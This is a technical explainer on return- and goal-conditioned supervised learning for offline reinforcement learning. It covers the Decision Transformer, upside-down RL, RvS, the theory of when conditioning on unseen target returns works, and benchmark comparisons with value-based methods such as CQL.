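# What return-conditioned and goal-conditioned sequence models do when asked for results outside their training data

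## How a model is trained to produce a requested result

Reinforcement learning trains a system to choose actions over time to collect as much reward as possible. In offline reinforcement learning, the system must learn to act well from a fixed set of recordings of a person or program acting, without any trials of its own. Most offline methods estimate how much reward each action will bring and take the action with the highest estimate. A simpler family of methods, which emerged in 2019, uses ordinary supervised learning to train a model to predict the next action in a recording from the situation at that moment and how the recording turned out. To use the model, an operator enters a desired outcome, such as a high score or a place to reach, and carries out the actions the model predicts.

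Researchers call this return-conditioned supervised learning when the outcome is a score, and goal-conditioned supervised learning when it is a state to reach. Its best-known form is the Decision Transformer (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021), which uses a transformer, the network design behind large language models.

An operator can enter any score, including one that no recording contains. The network will still output an action, because it produces an output for every input. Whether that action is good depends on the training procedure and on a short formula that follows from it.

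### A nine-square maze

In a simple example, a robot is on a grid of nine squares, with A, B and C in the top row, D, E and F in the middle and G, H and I at the bottom. It moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right. Each move subtracts 1 point from its score, and entering I, the exit, also adds 10. A run ends at the exit or after eight moves.

The state is whatever matters about the present situation: here the robot's square and, strictly, the number of moves it has left. The action is the move, and the reward is the number of points that the move brings. A trajectory is one recorded run from start to end, with its states, actions and rewards in order. Its return is the sum of its rewards, and the return-to-go at a given step is the part of that sum still to come. Here is a run that wandered a little on its way from A to I:

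| Square | Move | Reward | Return-to-go |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | −1 | 4 |
| B | down | −1 | 5 |
| E | left | −1 | 6 |
| D | down | −1 | 7 |
| G | right | −1 | 8 |
| H | right | +9 | 9 |

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The policy that produced the recordings is called the behaviour policy. It may be a skilled driver, a random number generator or a mixture of several programs, and the learner usually has no description of it beyond the recordings. The maze is a deterministic environment because a move to the right always succeeds. If the floor were icy and the robot sometimes slid the wrong way, the environment would be stochastic, meaning that the same action in the same state could lead to different outcomes.

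### Labelling, training and requesting

Training begins by labelling every recorded step with the return that followed it, as in the last column of the table. At E, the robot could have reached the exit in two moves, worth 8 points, but it turned left. For a learner that wants the highest score, this is a mistake. Labelled with a return of 6, the same move correctly demonstrates how to collect 6 points from E. *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (Kumar, Peng and Levine, 2019) builds on this observation by treating a mediocre run as a correct example of how to get the return that run got.

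Goal-conditioned models are trained the same way. *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning* (Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) treats any run as a successful demonstration of how to reach the places it got to, whatever its original aim. The move right from A was a step towards B, E, D, G, H and I. Pairing each of the run's seven squares with every later square gives 21 training examples, each with a starting state, an action, a goal and the number of moves taken to reach it.

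Next comes the training. The model receives a state and a label and outputs a probability for each action, and training adjusts the model so as to make the following sum as large as possible over all recorded steps:

sum of log π(a | s, g)

Here s is the recorded state, g its label, a the action that the recorded agent took, and π the model's probability for that action. This is the same kind of objective used to train an image classifier, and it never rewards the model for a high score.

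At test time the operator supplies g. In the maze, suppose the operator requests 6 points at A, the most that any route from A can earn. The model outputs "right", the robot moves to B and loses a point, and the procedure subtracts that reward of −1 from the target, which rises to 7. At B the model outputs "down", and at E the target is 8. The wandering run above no longer matches the target, since its label at E was 6. The relevant examples are those in which the robot went straight from E to the exit. After the last move the target is 0. If g is a goal instead of a return, there is no reward to subtract, and in the method of Ghosh and colleagues only the number of remaining moves decreases.

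Someone has to choose the initial target return. The tutorial *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) sets it to the maximum, but in practice people have to experiment. Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021), in *RvS*, tuned the target separately for each task and called the choice an unsolved problem for anyone who cannot test in the real environment. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, tried 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 times the maximum return for one of their models. Researchers thus routinely request returns at or beyond the edge of the data.

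### From upside-down reinforcement learning to the Decision Transformer

The practice of relabelling a run with the goal it happened to reach dates back to Leslie Kaelbling's work in 1993, but she and her successors used the relabelled data to estimate values. In December 2019, several groups proposed dropping the value estimates. Schmidhuber's *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (2019) takes rewards as inputs, in commands such as "get so much reward within so much time", instead of predicting them as ordinary reinforcement learning does. Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues ran the first experiments in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Kumar, Peng and Levine independently arrived at nearly the same algorithm, and Ghosh and colleagues developed the goal-conditioned version.

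All of these systems learned in a loop. The agent acted on a request, the procedure labelled the new run with the result it actually achieved, and the model trained on the enlarged data before the next round of requests. The requests were designed to overreach. Schmidhuber suggested asking for twice the highest reward so far, or for a location never reached before. Srivastava and colleagues made more modest requests, drawn from between the mean return of the best runs to date and one standard deviation above it. Falling short did little harm, because the run went into the data under its true label and the model could learn from it.

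Chen and colleagues removed the loop of collecting new data and retraining. Their Decision Transformer trains once on a fixed set of recordings, so its response to a request beyond the data is never corrected. This is why the question of what the model does with such a request became pressing after 2021. Later in 2021, Emmons and colleagues coined "RvS", short for reinforcement learning via supervised learning, for the whole approach. The name is also used for the simple network in their paper.

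### What the model takes as input

The Decision Transformer predicts each action from the last K steps, up to and including the current state. Each step contributes three items to the sequence: the return-to-go, the state and the action. Chen and colleagues set K to 30 for three of the four Atari games they tried, which makes a sequence of about 90 items.

The RvS network is a feedforward network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units. Its input is the current state with the target appended, and it has no memory of earlier steps. In the variant for returns, the target is the average reward per step over the rest of the run, not the sum. In the variant for goals, the target is a later state picked at random from the same run.

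Whether a model receives the history or only the current state affects which recordings it can use to choose an action. Suppose that in the data every robot that reached E through B then turned left, while robots that came through D went straight on to the exit. The RvS network receives only "E, target 8" and can use the recordings of robots that came through D. The Decision Transformer receives "A, then B, then E, target 8", and no recording matches that. Chen and colleagues suggest that history can also help, because it lets the transformer identify which of several behaviour policies produced the run so far, and so predict that policy's actions better.

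### The policy that unlimited data would produce

With enough recordings, simple counting could replace the network. The probability of choosing an action in state s with target g would be the share of recorded steps with that state and label that used that action. Srivastava and colleagues define the ideal policy this way and illustrate it with a world of four states, where the whole policy is a table with four rows. From the starting state, a request for 2 points in one step leads to the first action, and a request for 1 point in one step leads to the second. A request for 1 point in two steps leads to the first action again, because that action gives 2 points and the next step subtracts 1.

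Training a network on the objective above tends towards the same shares, since predicted probabilities score best on average when they equal the true frequencies. Bayes' rule then shows what those shares consist of. Write β(a | s) for the behaviour policy's probability of action a in state s, and P(g | s, a) for the probability that a recorded run which took action a in state s went on to achieve g. By the definition of conditional probability, the share of action a among the steps with label g is

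π(a | s, g) = P(a and g | s) / P(g | s)

and the probability of taking a and then achieving g is β(a | s) × P(g | s, a). Substituting gives

π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

Brandfonbrener and colleagues derive this expression and describe it as the behaviour policy reweighted by the distribution of future returns. The denominator, P(g | s), is the return coverage, meaning the probability of the requested return under the behaviour policy.

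Suppose that at A the recorded robots went right 80% of the time and down 20% of the time. Of those that went right, 10% finished with a return of 6 and 90% with a return of 4. Of those that went down, 60% finished with a return of 6, and the other 40% wandered until time ran out and got −8. The probability of a return of 6 from A is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.20. A model with a target of 6 therefore goes right with probability 0.08 / 0.20 = 0.4, half as often as the recorded robots, and down with probability 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.6, three times as often. With a target of 4 the model always goes right, and with a target of −8 it always goes down.

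Either move leaves the exit three moves away. The preference for going down comes from P(g | s, a), which depends on what the recorded robots did afterwards, and those that went down happened to find the short route more often. The preference does no harm here because moves are deterministic, so a model that matches the formula at every step earns exactly 6 whichever way it goes first. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind, with conditions on coverage and on how deterministic the environment is.

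If the recorded robots never took some action in a given state, β(a | s) is zero there, and no target can give that action a probability above zero. If the requested return never followed from that state, the numerator and the denominator are both zero and the formula is undefined. This happens with a request for 2 points at A. An eight-move route would earn 2 points, but none of the recorded robots took one.

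### Values and search

The more established way to learn from recordings uses Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected return after taking that action and then following a given policy. In the example, if the robot continues as the recorded robots did, going right has a Q-value of 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.2, and going down has a Q-value of 0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 8 = 0.4. Going right is far better by this measure, but a target of 6 made going down more likely because conditioning uses only the runs that matched the request, rather than averaging over all of them.

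A robot at A can earn 6 by either move if it then acts optimally instead of as the recorded robots did. Dynamic programming, the standard way to calculate this, works backwards from the exit. A robot at F or H can collect 9 by stepping into the exit. A robot at E can reach F or H in one move, so E is worth 9 − 1 = 8. By the same reasoning, B and D are worth 7 and A is worth 6. Each state's value is calculated from the values of its successors, and an action's value is its immediate reward plus the value of the state it leads to. Classical dynamic programming requires full knowledge of the rewards and of where each action leads, as Rawat (2026) explains in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*. Reinforcement learning can use sampled steps instead.

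Those steps can come from different runs. One recording may contain the step from A to B, another the step from B to E, and a third the last two moves to the exit. Dynamic programming can join them into a four-move route that no robot ever took, a process researchers call stitching. The method has drawbacks when neural networks estimate the values. Each estimate depends on other estimates, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues, who generally favour dynamic programming in theory, concede that current deep-learning versions are often unstable and hard to debug. Chen and colleagues conjecture that choosing actions to maximise a learned value function also exploits any errors in that function.

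Another alternative is search, which can use a model trained on the same recordings. A search procedure generates several candidate actions or whole plans, scores each against the target and carries out the best. In the maze, it would generate several routes from A, add up the points along each and take the route with the highest total. The Trajectory Transformer, which Michael Janner, Qiyang Li and Sergey Levine published in 2021, is trained much like the Decision Transformer but also predicts states and returns. Brandfonbrener and colleagues place it outside return-conditioned supervised learning because it plans with its learned model before it acts. A purely conditioned model outputs an action directly, without an outside procedure to generate and compare alternatives.

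### Requests that the data do not contain

With limited data, many requests have no exact match among the recordings, and Srivastava and colleagues give this as the reason to train a network instead of using a table. In their example, someone who has hit a ball a few times and seen how fast it went should understand that a higher speed takes a harder hit. A network that has learned such a regularity could act sensibly on a request that was not in its training data. Whether it does depends on which regularity the request requires, so it helps to distinguish between kinds of unseen target.

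A return may lie above any in the data. In goal-reaching tasks, a start and a goal may each be familiar although no recording leads from the one to the other. Or the goal may be a state that no recording visited at all. Each of these requests may be achievable, or it may be one that no policy could fulfil:

| Unseen target | Achievable | Impossible for any policy |
|---|---|---|
| A return above any in the data | 6 points from A, when every recorded run from A earned 4 or less | 20 points from A |
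| A start and a goal never paired | From A to I, when all runs from A stopped short of the exit but crossed the path of runs from C that reached it | From A to I in three moves |
| A goal never visited | C, when no robot happened to enter it | A square with walls on all sides |

The pairing problem also arises with returns, because a return can be common in the data but never occur from a particular state. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a world with three states in which one group of runs starts at s0 and never earns anything, while another starts at s1 and always earns 1. Both groups pass through s2, where the rewarding action is available, so a robot starting from s0 could earn a return of 1. But P(g | s) for that return is zero at s0, so the formula is undefined there, just as it would be for a return of 1,000.

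A target can also become impossible in the middle of a run. Suppose the robot starts at A with a target of 6, moves to B and then moves back by mistake. Each move costs a point, and subtracting the two negative rewards raises the target to 8, but the robot is back at A, where the highest possible return is 6. Srivastava and colleagues saw this problem in only one standard task, a simulated moon lander. They dealt with it by capping the target at an estimate of the highest return the environment allows, which somebody has to supply. A network trained only on returns of 4 and below has no examples showing that 6 is attainable and 20 is not.

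## The view that conditioning on a target is enough

The most optimistic view is that conditioning on a target is a complete method for learning to act. On this view, given enough recordings and a suitable network, an operator can get good behaviour just by asking for it, without estimating values or searching through plans. Schmidhuber stated the idea in his subtitle, "Don't Predict Rewards – Just Map Them to Actions". Chen and colleagues tested whether modelling trajectories could replace conventional reinforcement learning algorithms, and reported improving on the recorded behaviour "without the need for dynamic programming".

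### The case for conditioning

The idea faces an old objection. A supervised learner is given the right answer for each input, whereas a reinforcement learner only finds out how well its own answer did. In 2004 Andrew Barto and Thomas Dietterich considered whether reinforcement learning problems could be turned into supervised ones and concluded: "In general, there is no way to do this." Srivastava and colleagues quote this conclusion and respond by changing the task. If the learner's job is to carry out requests, the relabelled recordings already contain right answers.

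Schmidhuber calculates that a single run of 1,000 steps yields about half a million examples of how to get a certain reward in a certain time. Ghosh and colleagues say their goal-conditioned method needs no hand-written reward, expert demonstrations or learned value function.

Supporters also expect conditioning to make training more stable. Most value-based methods use bootstrapping, which means they compute each estimate from other estimates, so the values the network learns to match shift whenever the network changes. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto called the combination of bootstrapping, a flexible function such as a neural network, and data from another policy the "deadly triad" because together they can make training unstable. Training a neural network on a fixed dataset already involves the last two. Conditioning avoids bootstrapping, so its labels stay the same throughout training.

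Bootstrapping also passes information about a reward backwards one step at a time, which is slow when the reward comes long after the action that earned it. Chen and colleagues tested this in a grid world with three rooms, where the agent gets a reward for reaching a door in the last room only if it picked up a key in the first. After training on 1,000 random runs, the Decision Transformer succeeded 71.8% of the time. Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), a leading value-based method that keeps its estimates pessimistic, succeeded 13.1% of the time. With 10,000 random runs, the figures were 94.6% and 13.3%. A model that only imitated the successful runs did about as well as the Decision Transformer, at 69.9% and 95.1%. The experiment is good evidence for using the outcome of a whole run, but it does not show that the outcome has to be an input to the model.

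The remaining arguments concern scale and flexibility. Because training is ordinary prediction, engineers can reuse the transformer designs and training methods that worked for language. Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues (2023), in *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, found that five times as much data multiplied the Decision Transformer's average Atari score by 2.5. One model can also serve many targets, while a standard value-based method trains for a single objective. But Emmons and colleagues needed larger networks than researchers normally use for imitation, and explain that the network must represent the policies for every other target as well as the best policy.

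### The founding experiments

Chen and colleagues compared their model, the Decision Transformer, with value-based methods on two benchmarks, the first of which was four Atari games. They trained it on 500,000 steps, 1% of the recordings of an agent that had learned the games by trial and error. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a professional gamer scores 100, it beat the value-based method CQL on Breakout (267.5 against 211.1) and Seaquest (2.5 against 1.7), came close on Pong (106.1 against 111.9) and lost badly on Qbert (15.4 against 104.2). The Breakout score varied by almost 100 points between the three training runs, so that lead is weak evidence.

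The second benchmark, D4RL, is a public collection of recordings for offline reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues used its three simulated walking and running robots, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker. Each robot has three datasets: one from a mediocre policy, one from the training history of an agent that reached the same level, and one that mixes mediocre and expert runs. On a scale where an expert scores 100, the Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 over the nine datasets, compared with 63.9 for CQL and 46.4 for a model that imitated every run without a target.

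The lead over CQL depended on old numbers. Chen and colleagues had copied CQL's scores from the paper that introduced it, and those scores came from an early version of the datasets. Emmons and colleagues point out that a later version fixed errors in the data, which makes the published scores no longer comparable. When they retrained CQL on the corrected version, its score on Hopper's training-history dataset was 97.8 instead of 48.6, and on Walker's it was 86.1 instead of 26.7. The averages over the same nine datasets then look like this:

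| Method | Original comparison | Corrected datasets |
|---|---|---|
| CQL | 63.9 | 80.6 |
| Decision Transformer | 74.7 | 74.7 |
| Imitation of the best 10% of runs | not reported | 74.0 |
| RvS network with a target return | not reported | 71.7 |
| Imitation of all runs | 46.4 | 51.8 |

The much simpler RvS network came within three points of the transformer. Emmons and colleagues took this as support for conditioning in general, since it suggested that performance came mostly from the supervised objective and little from the sequence model. Their network did worst on recordings of random behaviour, where it averaged 3.8 and CQL averaged 10.1.

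Emmons and colleagues got their strongest results by conditioning on goals. D4RL's AntMaze tasks, in which a four-legged robot has to walk to a particular place in a maze, were designed to require stitching, and few recordings, if any, show the whole journey. Conditioned on the goal's location, their network averaged 53.5, ahead of CQL's published 50.6. Conditioned on returns, it averaged 25.6, and the Decision Transformer averaged 19.8. The comparison with CQL is not quite even, because the goal-conditioned network was given the goal's location, while the value-based methods had to infer it from rewards. But CQL's published score was also hard to reproduce. When Emmons and colleagues ran CQL on these mazes themselves, it scored 11.4, which illustrates the fragility that supporters of conditioning complain about in value-based methods.

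They also trained the network on random behaviour in five other tasks and asked it to reach randomly chosen goals. It succeeded 62% of the time on average, against 58% for the method of Ghosh and colleagues, which could collect new data as it learned. That method did better on four of the five tasks, so the network's higher average comes from one very good result, on opening a door.

### Conditioning or just filtering?

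Asking for a high return may simply pick out the best recordings. If so, one could discard the rest and imitate only those, a method known as filtered behaviour cloning. Chen and colleagues compared the two approaches on eight D4RL datasets. Imitating the top 10% of the data averaged 56.7, the Decision Transformer averaged 56.1, and CQL's old scores averaged 43.5.

On Atari, by contrast, imitating the top 10% of the data scored 28.5 on Breakout and 2.5 on Pong, while the Decision Transformer scored 267.5 and 106.1. Chen and colleagues conclude that when data is scarce, the Decision Transformer learns from runs very different from the requested one, which a filter discards. They add that a filter is unrealistic because finding the best cut-off takes trials in the environment. Choosing a target return also takes such trials.

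The Atari results are the best evidence in the founding papers that conditioning does something filtering the data cannot. The D4RL results suggest otherwise. In AntMaze, imitating only the successful runs scored 41.4 on average, well above both return-conditioned models. Emmons and colleagues also varied the requested return on one dataset and concluded that their network was in effect copying a subset of the demonstrations.

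### What later comparisons found

Bhargava and colleagues compared CQL, plain imitation and the Decision Transformer on D4RL and on Robomimic, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. They found CQL preferable on D4RL's ordinary rewards, and the Decision Transformer preferable when the recordings were poor, the tasks were long, or the rewards were sparse, meaning that the agent receives nothing until the run ends. This claim was narrower than the original one, and it fitted an early result from Chen and colleagues, who delayed all of Hopper's rewards to the last step. CQL's scores fell to between 2 and 9, while the Decision Transformer's stayed between 60 and 107.

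In *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Omori, Dong and Ross (2025) repeated the sparse-reward experiments and added a method those experiments had left out, filtered cloning with a small feedforward network. For D4RL, they moved each run's total reward to its final step and kept the top 10% of runs on every dataset, without tuning the cut-off. Filtered cloning scored highest on seven of the nine datasets and averaged 78.2, against 75.4 for the Decision Transformer and 40.8 for CQL. On two robot-arm tasks, it succeeded 89% of the time and the Decision Transformer 86%. The filtered-cloning network had about half as many parameters as the Decision Transformer and trained in a third of the time.

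Most of these differences are smaller than the variation between training runs. The clearest gap is on Hopper's training-history dataset, where the filter scored 93.5 and the Decision Transformer 71.6. The experiments therefore show that the filter performs at least as well with less compute, but not that it performs much better. Omori and colleagues' explanation is that when the only reward comes at the end, the return-to-go is the same at every step of an episode, so it only distinguishes good episodes from bad ones, which the filter already does.

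Their paper also contains some evidence for conditioning. A Decision Transformer trained only on the filtered runs did worse on D4RL than one trained on everything (72.9 against 75.4), so it seems to have learned something from the weaker runs. On the robot arms, the one trained on filtered runs did better (91% against 86%). Omori and colleagues argue from earlier papers that the Decision Transformer is not preferable with ordinary rewards either, but they did not run those experiments or return to Atari, where the filter had failed.

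In *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept the conditioning and changed the network. They observe that the model needs only the latest return-to-go, because the earlier ones add nothing except the rewards it has already received. They removed the returns-to-go from the transformer's input and used the latest one to rescale its output just before the model predicts an action. The average of their individual scores on the nine D4RL datasets rose from 75.0 to 82.6, with nearly half of the gain coming from a single dataset.

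That average is higher than those of two newer value-based methods in the table, TD3+BC at 75.3 and IQL at 77.0. It is also far above CQL's 63.9, but those CQL scores are identical to the ones Chen and colleagues copied in 2021. It is only about two points above the CQL that Emmons and colleagues retrained. A Decision Transformer variant guided by a learned value function has the highest average in the table, 84.1.

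Two more variants from 2026 do little to settle the benchmark question. Waide and Lieck (2026), in *Decision Titan*, keep the Decision Transformer's training objective and add a memory that lets it use information from 20 times further back than its normal input. They tested it mainly on remembering a list of instructions. All the recordings came from a perfect policy and had the same return, so a target return could not select among them. Ni, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *DT-JEPA*, argue that the return is a poor target because very different futures can add up to the same score. Their model instead conditions on a learned summary of the future, which it predicts itself, and reportedly outperforms earlier Decision Transformers on D4RL. When the objective changes, however, they collect new runs and train a Q-value estimator to adjust the policy rather than just entering a new target, which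 gives up part of the claim that conditioning is enough.

### What the view requires on unseen targets

A filtered imitator copies the best runs and has no target to change, so nobody can ask it for a better or different result. Conditioning can offer more than a filter only if the model generalises, meaning that it learns from runs with other outcomes and responds sensibly to requests that no run fulfilled. Supporters accept this. Schmidhuber expects a trained system to "extrapolate" to commands such as getting even more reward in even less time, and Emmons and colleagues say that the policy must "generalize well to new goals or conditioning variables".

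The formula for the ideal policy is undefined for a return that never occurred in the training data, so the network alone determines the response. On this view, the target is one more input, like a robot's speed or the angle of a joint. A network trained on data from a robot walking at several speeds can usually handle a speed in between, and supporters expect the same for an unfamiliar target.

Conditioning on a target can be enough only if the target strongly influences the action, which is hard to arrange. Srivastava and colleagues found that appending the command to the state gave very inconsistent results, so they switched to designs in which the command multiplies other signals inside the network, so that training could not easily leave it unused. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues found that hiding the old returns from the transformer barely changed its average (75.0 to 75.3),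 and that almost all the improvement came from the new way of feeding in the latest return.

The target must also change the action in the right direction beyond the training data, and here the comparison with other inputs is weaker. Supervised learning normally assumes that new inputs resemble the training inputs, and an operator who requests a record score deliberately breaks that assumption. As a partial remedy, Schmidhuber proposes training the model on additional commands of the form "more than this much reward", where the amount is half, three-quarters or seven-eighths of what a run earned. The operator can then request more than the best return so far. Both that number and the words "more than" appeared in training, but not together.

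The usual check on generalisation is to hold back some of the data and measure the prediction error on it. When Emmons and colleagues did this on a simulated kitchen task, settings with nearly identical errors had scores that differed by a factor of up to 1.4. Held-back data also contains only outcomes that somebody achieved, so a low error on it is no evidence about how the model will handle a request that nobody has ever fulfilled.

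## The view that conditioning cannot replace dynamic programming

The case for conditioning relies on a network's ability to generalise. Brandfonbrener and colleagues first analyse return-conditioned supervised learning (RCSL) without assuming any generalisation. They find that even the ideal model that unlimited data would produce acts optimally only under conditions that dynamic programming does not need. They recommend RCSL for tasks that meet these conditions, but argue that its gap to dynamic programming "cannot be bridged within the RCSL paradigm".

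Proponents of this view argue that when a run goes wrong after a good move, conditioning gives that move a low label, so the ideal model ignores it when the operator asks for a high return. Tuning the target or enlarging the network does not change the labels. Dynamic programming learns from each step separately, so it counts a good move as good whatever happened later in the run.

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Free from Bellman Completeness*, proved a strict version of this point. They constructed two deterministic worlds that have different rewards but produce identical training examples once every step is labeled with its return-to-go. Each example is a separate triple of state, label and action. The triples do not show which step followed which, so a step's reward cannot be recovered by comparing its label with the next one. A method that learns only from these triples and acts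 on the current state learns the same policy in both worlds. In one of them, its return is at least 0.5 below the best possible, where the reward for a single step is at most 1. The recordings contain every action in every state, which would be enough for dynamic programming in a small deterministic world.

### How close the result comes to the request

The first theorem of Brandfonbrener and colleagues limits how far the achieved return can fall short of the request. Every reward lies between 0 and 1 and every run lasts H steps, so no return exceeds H. The theorem has three assumptions:

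1. Return coverage: from every starting state, the behaviour policy earns the requested return with probability at least α. For a request of 6 points at A in the maze, α was 0.20.
2. Near determinism: every action in every state has one usual result, meaning a particular reward and a particular next state, and anything else happens with probability at most ε.
3. Consistency: the target falls by exactly the reward received at each step, as it does in the standard procedure.

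If all three hold, then for the ideal model

average requested return − average achieved return ≤ ε(1/α + 2)H²

The result also covers the Decision Transformer, provided that the "state" includes the history of the run.

When ε is 0, the proof is short. By the formula for the ideal policy, the model takes action a₁ in the starting state s₁ with probability

β(a₁ | s₁) × P(g | s₁, a₁) / P(g | s₁)

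Suppose a₁ brings reward r and leads to s₂. Because it always does, earning g from s₁ after this action is the same event as earning g − r from s₂, and g − r is exactly the new target. The numerator for the first step therefore equals the denominator for the second. Multiplying the probabilities of all H steps cancels these terms in pairs. For a run that earns g, this leaves

β(a₁ | s₁) × β(a₂ | s₂) × … / P(g | s₁)

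with one factor β for each step, and for every other run it leaves zero. The model thus reproduces the recorded runs that earned the target, in their original proportions, and no others.

It follows that the model acts optimally if the world is deterministic, the best achievable return has nonzero probability in the data, and the operator requests exactly that return. The starting state can still be random, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues consider this setting rich enough for problems such as robotics. In a nearly deterministic world, some target return brings the model within ε(1/α + 3)H² of the optimum, but the operator has to know which one.

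Randomness adds to the bound in two ways. An unusual result can occur at any of the H steps and lower the return by up to H points, which contributes εH². Unusual results also keep terms in the proof from cancelling exactly, because some recorded runs reached the target by luck, and dividing by the small number P(g | s₁) gives those runs more influence. This contributes up to ε(1/α + 1)H². Suppose H is 20 and one action in a thousand has an unusual result. With α at 0.1, the model falls short by at most 0.001 × 12 × 400 = 4.8 points out of 20. With α at 0.01, the limit is 40.8 points, which exceeds the 20 available, so the bound guarantees nothing. Brandfonbrener and colleagues also constructed small worlds with random rewards in which the actual loss is as large as the bound allows, up to a constant factor.

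The theorem concerns a single round of training on fixed data. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025), co-written by the method's inventors Srivastava and Schmidhuber, studies models that then collect new runs and train on them again. For worlds with finitely many states, and ignoring errors from networks and small samples, the paper proves that repeated training reaches optimal behaviour if the world is deterministic, and near-optimal behaviour after any finite number of rounds if it is close enough to deterministic. In some other worlds, a tiny change in the probabilities can change the result abruptly. These findings support the near-determinism condition.

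For a return that never occurs in the data, α is zero and the bound is infinite. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about requests for a return higher than any in the data, even in a deterministic environment.

### When the right request is too rare

α is the smallest probability, over all states, of the target that applies in that state. With unlimited data and no randomness, any α above zero is enough, but with limited data its size matters. A second theorem of Brandfonbrener and colleagues bounds the extra loss from learning the ideal policy imperfectly. The bound has α in its denominator, so it grows as α shrinks. It falls only with the fourth root of the number of recorded runs, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many runs.

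The next example shows how small α can become in a deterministic world with only four states. From the start, s1, the good action leads to s2 and the bad one to s3. The agent earns 1 point each time it chooses to continue at s2, and half a point each time at s3. The other action in either state ends the earning. The recorded agent picks its first action by coin toss, then continues with probability 0.1 at s2 and 0.5 at s3, so it is more likely to stop in the state where continuing earns more.

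To earn k points, the agent has to continue k times at s2 or 2k times at s3. Brandfonbrener and colleagues put the probability of starting with the good action and earning k points at 0.5 × 0.1^k, and the same probability for the bad action at 0.5 × 0.25^k. Each extra point multiplies the odds that the agent started with the bad action by 2.5. The table applies these formulas to runs of 20 steps.

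| Requested return | Recorded runs that earned it | Chance that the ideal model makes the good first move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1 in 6 | 29% |
| 5 | about 1 in 2,000 | 1% |
| 9 | about 1 in 500,000 | 0.03% |
| More than 10 | at most 1 in 20 billion | 100% |

The good action becomes the more likely choice only in the last row, because no run through s3 can earn that much. A recorded run earns more than H/2 with probability at most 0.5 × 10^(−H/2), which for H = 20 is 0.5 × 10^(−10). Every two steps added to H make such a run ten times rarer. Requesting 0 points does not help either, since the resulting policy is worse than the recorded agent.

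Dynamic programming needs very little data here. About 5 in every 100 runs include the key step, in which the agent continues at s2, earns 1 point and stays there. From that step and its counterpart at s3, a backward calculation with 19 steps left gives the good first move a value of 19 points and the bad one a value of 9.5.

A network might still do better than the ideal model by generalising to requests that nobody fulfilled. In the recordings from this world, however, the bad first move becomes more likely with each higher request from 1 to 9 points. A network that extended this trend to a request of 15 would almost always choose the bad move.

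Conditioning should benefit when low-return runs contain useful information about high returns, because the conditioned model trains on all the data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove similar guarantees for filtered cloning, but the filter may have to keep only an exponentially small fraction of the data to match the best policy.

### The point-mass and benchmark experiments

The four-state world is a calculation with no network in it. To see whether networks run into the same trouble, Brandfonbrener and colleagues simulated a point that moves around a plane with a goal region at its centre. They recorded 100 runs of 400 steps from a random walk that drifted towards the top right. Then they attached three different reward functions to these recordings:

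- The dense reward is 1 inside the goal and declines gradually with distance from it.
- The sparse reward is 1 inside the goal and 0 everywhere else.
- The "ring of fire" reward is 1 inside the goal, −1 in a band around it and 0 elsewhere.

The recorded movements stay the same and only the returns change, so the comparison isolates the effect of return coverage. With the dense reward, the RvS network and the Decision Transformer performed well, though not as well as IQL, one of the two value-based methods in the test. Both struggled with the sparse reward, and neither learned to earn a positive return with the ring of fire. The ring has a larger area than the goal, so a random walk that reaches the goal has usually lost more points in the ring than it gains in the goal, and few recordings, if any, end with a positive return.

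Brandfonbrener and colleagues tried six target returns for the Decision Transformer, from 0 to 300, and all gave poor results, so one badly chosen target does not explain the failure. They designed the task to expose this weakness and trained each model only three times. The experiment shows that the mechanism affects real networks in a deterministic environment, but not how often practical tasks resemble this one.

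The same comparison on the D4RL benchmark covered mazes, a running robot and a simulated hand that manipulates a pen. The value-based methods, IQL and TD3+BC, did better than both conditioned models and both kinds of imitation on most datasets. The gap was widest in the AntMaze tasks, where the recorded behaviour is highly random and success requires stitching. None of these tasks has random dynamics, so the cause must lie in the data.

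Later tests on the same mazes gave similar results. In *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the RvS network scored between 54 and 60 out of 100 in the smallest maze and at most 0.2 in the medium-sized ones, with each of three target returns. The paper's table lists Decision Transformer scores of 59 and 53 for the two datasets from the smallest maze and 0 for both medium-maze datasets.

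The pen task produced the opposite result. Its human dataset contains only 25 runs, all by people who were fairly good at the task. The Decision Transformer did best, IQL matched the conditioned methods, and TD3+BC was highly unstable. Brandfonbrener and colleagues attribute this to coverage, because the human runs include the good returns that conditioning needs but pass through too few of the possible states for reliable value estimates. On a pen dataset with 5,000 expert runs, dynamic programming recovered.

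They conclude that conditioning suits deterministic tasks with good recordings. Bhargava and colleagues later found the Decision Transformer preferable to the value-based CQL when the recordings were poor. The two studies used partly different tasks and different value-based methods for comparison, so they may disagree more because of those methods than because of conditioning.

### What dynamic programming needs in return

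Supporters of conditioning can reply that dynamic programming makes strong assumptions of its own. With few states, it can store the values in a table and is reliable. With many states, a network has to estimate the values, and the guarantees then usually require two conditions besides good data. The first is realizability, which means that the network can represent the correct Q-values. The second, Bellman completeness, is harder to satisfy. Each step of dynamic programming replaces a candidate set of Q-values with an updated set, and completeness requires that the network can represent the updated set whenever it can represent the candidate set. Otherwise each step introduces an error that later steps build on.

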